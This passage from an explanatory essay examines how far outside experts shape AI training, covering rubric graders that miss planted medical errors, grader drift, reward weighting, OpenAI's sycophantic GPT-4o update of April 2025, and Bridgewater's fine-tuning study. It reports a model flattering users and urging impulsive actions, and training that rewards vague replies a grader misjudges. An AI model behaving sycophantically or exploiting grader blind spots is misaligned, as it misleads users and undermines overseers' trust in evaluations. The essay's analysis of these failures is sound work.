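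Even a perfect grader can't catch errors the rubric doesn't cover. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers by OpenAI's o3 to medical questions and had another model insert a single error in each, such as a wrong dose. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

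The researchers then scored both versions of each answer with the benchmark's own rubric. The most common result was a tie. HealthBench's rubrics scored the original higher in 59.9% of cases, counting each tie as half a case, when guessing would give 50%. HealthBench Professional's rubrics did little better than guessing, perhaps because they had about two criteria per question, compared with HealthBench's eleven. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the reviewers agreed unanimously that these errors mattered.

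Ties were also the most common result with two other graders, so a better grader alone would not solve this. Checking each claim against search results did better, flagging the planted error in about 78% of 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally. But it also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those flags were correct.

### Checking the grader again after training

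A grader that passes a comparison with physicians can become less accurate without changing, because the responses change. Suppose it misjudges every reply that mentions a subject vaguely and no others. If 4% of replies are vague, it is right 96% of the time. Once training has rewarded vague replies until they make up half the total, the same grader is wrong half the time. Mahmoud's team observed this kind of drift with its weak grader. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with physicians before anyone could train a model on HealthBench, so the comparison can't show how reliable GPT-4.1 is at grading responses from a model trained on its grades.

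Rising reward scores do not show that the labels are reliable. Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger groups. The selected replies' scores rose as the groups grew for every reward model, including one trained with half its labels reversed. That model's selections scored no better than random choices when rated by a reward model trained on the original labels.

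A proper recheck would use fresh responses from the trained model, with extra samples of those that earned the highest rewards. Physicians who had not written the criteria would grade them without seeing the grader's verdict. Some responses should contain planted errors, so that the check covers what the rubric leaves out as well as how the grader applies it. For reward models, Wu found statistical tests that detect reversed labels even when only 10% are reversed, but the tests require either several trained copies of the reward model or one copy known to be clean. A developer could meet the second condition by keeping a small set of labels from specialists it had watched at work. Watching them would also show that no chatbot had written the labels.

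## Who decides how far the experts' judgement shapes the model?

Even with accurate labels and a reliable grader, the developer usually decides how far the experts' judgement shapes the released model. The developer recruits the experts, decides what to ask them, combines their judgements with other rewards, and chooses which version to release. Calling the training "driven" by outside experts therefore overstates their role, which is closer to that of a consultant whose report the client may follow, amend or ignore.

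### Where an expert's view can be lost

The developer influences the panel's verdict by choosing its members. A company that recruited only psychiatrists with the cautious outlook of Expert A in Jafari's study would probably train a more guarded chatbot, even if it never outvoted any of them.

Experts also judge only what the developer shows them. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI chose to begin its work on severe symptoms with psychosis and mania, and the clinicians it consulted endorsed that focus. A clinician who thought eating disorders were more urgent might have told the company, but the task of rating replies to prompts about mania has no obvious place for that opinion. Staff and close advisers then turn the experts' views into criteria and points. Changing the points for one criterion can reverse what a model learns from a prompt, as in the example of the father with chest pain.

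The developer's weighting of the rewards can have the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose a user wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine because they feel better. Reply A advises them to speak to the prescriber first, and reply B congratulates them on trusting their instincts. A psychiatrist's rubric gives A 0.9 and B 0.4, while a model that predicts users' approval gives A 0.4 and B 0.8. If each signal counts for half, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.60, so training favours A. If the developer cuts the rubric's share to 40%, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.64. The model now learns to congratulate the user, even though the psychiatrist's criteria are the same and the grader has applied them correctly.

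A small share can still have a large influence. In Jagadeesh's experiment, replacing 5% of the reinforcement learning data improved scores on 44 of 53 evaluations. Much depends on the other rewards. An expert's criteria can have a large effect when the other rewards barely differ between replies, but very little when users strongly prefer the reply the expert would reject.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

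The decision to release a model is the best documented of the developer's choices, because OpenAI made a bad one in April 2025 and then explained it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how the company chose the update to GPT-4o that flattered users. Engineers built many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing their responses. Users preferred one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

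OpenAI had already shifted the training in the same direction by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It doesn't say whose judgement the primary signal represented, so users' ratings may not have displaced experts' ratings. But if OpenAI is right, adding a reward can weaken one that the developer hasn't changed.

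Before the launch, expert testers talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers were OpenAI's own experienced model designers, not outsiders, and they knew its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI doesn't describe them as clinicians, although a psychiatrist might have recognised the update's tendency to validate doubts and urge impulsive actions.

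OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), so the testers had no measurements to support their impression. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal review, but nobody outside the company can check this without the testers' notes.

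After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

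*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI made no specific commitment not to repeat the mistake, and argues that a company should at least find out why testers are uneasy before it launches. The objection is a little harsh, since OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence comes close to such a commitment. But OpenAI still decides which evidence is serious enough to block a launch, and it didn't give testers a veto.

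Even the withdrawal involved a compromise that OpenAI made alone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it went back to a late-March version that was also sycophantic, because an older one would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. If employees with direct access to OpenAI's leaders could not stop the launch, an outside physician paid by the hour to rate responses would presumably find it harder still.

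### When outsiders run the training

The answer is different when an outside organisation trains its own copy of a model. Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, did this with Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company whose Tinker service lets customers train models without managing the computers. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes an attempt to teach a model which documents the fund's investors would find worth reading.

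The study covers six tasks. In three, the model judges relevance by deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates, or whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. In the other three, it separates useful content from boilerplate in documents and emails. Investors find these judgements easy to make but hard to explain. For example, they considered an article on new tariffs against China relevant to American markets but one on Donald Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant, although both combine geopolitics with finance.

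Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors whose workers were not experts, and models trained on those labels performed poorly. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they realised that many of the labels were wrong. To avoid paying investors to check every label, they trained a model on the vendors' labels and tested it on the same documents. Where the model's answer differed from the vendors' label, they sent the document to their investors. They kept a separate set of documents for the final test.

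This saves expert time in much the same way as the targeted labelling that Xu's team tested, and it has the same weakness. If the vendors' workers made a mistake consistently, there would be no disagreement to alert an investor.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They began with GRPO, which produced a large improvement but left accuracy below the 80% that Bridgewater's investors expect from a system they can trust. Three changes took it further:

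- **Batching.** Training on one task at a time in rotation, instead of mixing all six in each batch, improved accuracy by 12.1%.
- **Limits on updates.** A formula called CISPO, used with different upper and lower limits on how heavily parts of a response can count in an update, improved it by 10.1% over the original formula.
- **A moving teacher.** The reward included a penalty for drifting away from a "teacher" model. Every 20 updates, the latest version became the new teacher if it had set a new record on validation data. This added 3.1% compared with keeping the original model as the teacher.

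Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in the version of the study on Thinking Machines' site, also give the accuracy of the leading commercial models with two kinds of prompt. The basic prompt only stated the task, and the other contained instructions written by Bridgewater's experts.

| Model | Basic prompt | Experts' prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1% | 74.3% |
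| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 78.0% |

Bridgewater's trained model reached 84.7% accuracy, made 29.8% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5, and cost 13.8 times less to run. But the experts' written instructions had already raised the commercial models' accuracy by 24 to 32 percentage points without any training. Investors can evidently put much of their judgement into words, at least once someone asks them to sort articles into "relevant and interesting", "relevant but uninteresting" and "irrelevant". Training seems to have helped most with the judgement they could not explain.

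Bridgewater trained models on the vendors' labels and then on labels its investors had corrected, which is close to the missing experiment in which only the rater changes. But the study reports only that the earlier models performed poorly, so the size of the difference is unknown. The engineering also mattered. Each of the first two changes to the recipe improved performance by more than the trained model's final lead over GPT-5.5, so good labels with an ordinary recipe might not have beaten GPT-5.5.

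Accuracy here means agreement with Bridgewater's investors. That is the right test for a tool they will use themselves, but it doesn't show that the model chooses documents that lead to better investments. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* adds that both companies have an interest in the result. Still, the investors' influence on this model is much clearer than that of the clinicians who worked with OpenAI, because Bridgewater chose the questions, corrected the labels, set the reward and decided how accurate the model had to be.

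### Customers who supply their own grader

OpenAI offered a more restricted form of this control through reinforcement fine-tuning. A customer uploaded prompts and a grader, and OpenAI's system used the grader's scores as the reward. In OpenAI's example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of the reward depends on choosing the right verdict from "yes", "no" and "needs review", and the other half on a language model's score for the explanation. The customer could change the criteria or how much each one counted, whereas OpenAI's physicians can't do this for ChatGPT on their own authority.

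The customer's control was limited. The service worked only with o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and OpenAI screened the training data for safety. The service was also meant for tasks on which experts working independently reach the same answer. A hospital could have used it to train a model to apply an agreed diagnostic guideline, but it would have been a poor fit for the questions on which Jafari's psychiatrists disagreed. Bridgewater's tasks avoid this difficulty because they reduce the investor's taste to a choice between labels or a position in a document, so a program can compare the model's answer with the investor's.

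These customers depend on a company that can withdraw the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, inactive customers lost it on July 2, and active customers cannot create new training jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI also scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23, 2026. A customer could keep its prompts and grading criteria after that date, but would have to use them to train another model.

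Other companies still sell similar services. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced training for open models including Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Open models give the outside organisation more control, because it can keep a copy of the trained model.

None of this changes the model the public uses. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* describes the result of OpenAI's service as a new, private version, so a hospital that used the service would have improved its own assistant without changing ChatGPT's advice. A possible exception is the fine-tuning data that some customers shared with OpenAI in return for special prices. If OpenAI used that data in later training, a customer's expertise could reach the public model, but the customer would no longer control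 how. Outside experts therefore have less authority over a model with hundreds of millions of users than over one with few.

### Who should have the last word?

Developers have good reasons to keep the final decision. Experts disagree, so someone has to choose between them, and a chatbot that followed a different psychiatrist in each conversation would be hard to trust. The chatbot also has to handle medicine, law and family quarrels in a single conversation, while each panel of experts judges only its own field. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* makes a related point, that a single default can't capture every preference among 500 million weekly users. A developer must also be able to refuse a reward that would make a model dangerous, even if a qualified person wrote it.

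Accountability is another reason for the company to decide. When OpenAI appointed an outside council on well-being in October 2025, it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make" (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). By November, it faced five wrongful death lawsuits. It would be unfair to hold a company responsible for a model's behaviour while letting people who bear none of the legal risk determine it.

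But the company that is responsible for the product also profits from its use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that aimed to increase daily active users by 5% by year's end. An outside psychiatrist has no such target, and this independence is the strongest reason to give experts more authority.

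Professional responsibility is a weaker reason at present. A doctor who treats patients answers to a licensing body for the advice and can refuse an employer's instruction on that ground, but a doctor who rates a chatbot's replies has no patient and may never learn whether the company used the ratings. Professional duty would protect users only if the doctor knew what the ratings were for and had some right to object to their misuse.

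The council's first serious disagreement with OpenAI shows how little formal power it had. The company planned an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic text. The council unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Its members warned of unhealthy emotional dependence and expected minors to get around the protections. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI continued the work anyway, and that its age checks at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time.

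In March, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from all three groups, so the council may have influenced the outcome but could not decide it. The dispute was about a product feature rather than a reward, but a company that can go against its advisors' unanimous advice on a feature can also go against experts' advice on a rubric.

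The developer's best argument for control is that someone must decide when experts disagree, but this doesn't apply when they are unanimous. A sensible rule would leave the final decision with the company but require it to answer a panel's unanimous objection in writing before a launch. This rule would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because only some of the testers were uneasy. The critic of that launch proposed requiring an investigation of any repeated concern, which would cover such cases but cause some delay.

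### What an outsider can check

OpenAI names the members of its council, but its announcement of the October 2025 update doesn't name any of the 170 clinicians or give their pay or instructions. Most of what is public about its contractors' instructions and pay comes from leaks, job advertisements and interviews. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the company zero on disclosing the instructions behind its human-generated data and zero on disclosing the working practices of the people who produce it.

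The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed many of the indicators and added new companies, so the fall doesn't precisely measure a decline in openness. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. IBM scored 95, which suggests that companies don't need to be this secretive, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have less to lose from openness.

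Experts' independence is also hard to judge from a list of names. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists Sara Johansen of Stanford among the council's eight original members. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) shows that by August 2026 Johansen was the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. The appointment may give clinical judgement more weight inside OpenAI, but it turns an outside adviser into an employee. Readers need dates and financial ties to know which role a person held when giving advice.

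The table lists what OpenAI has published about each of its decisions and what someone outside the company would need to trace the experts' influence.

| Decision | What OpenAI has published | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Who the experts are | Numbers, countries, specialties and some advisers' names | Qualifications, pay and other ties to the company |
| What they judge | The broad subjects and some sample conversations | How staff chose the prompts, and which subjects experts asked to add |
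| What earns a reward | HealthBench's criteria, published as a test | The experts' drafts beside the criteria used in training |
| How rewards combine | The kinds of signal, without their weights | The weights, and results with the experts' signal removed |
| How to settle disagreement | Agreement of 71% to 77% for one update | Individual ratings, and the reasons for overruling anyone |
| Whether to release | An account of the GPT-4o decision after it went wrong | Testers' objections and the company's replies, with dates |

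Some secrecy is reasonable. Clinicians may not want users to contact them about a chatbot's advice, and a published guide to self-harm conversations could help people get around the safeguards. An independent auditor could examine the names and criteria in confidence and publish only the findings. But the auditor can't tell from these records what the model would have done without the experts, and would also need results from a copy trained without their input.
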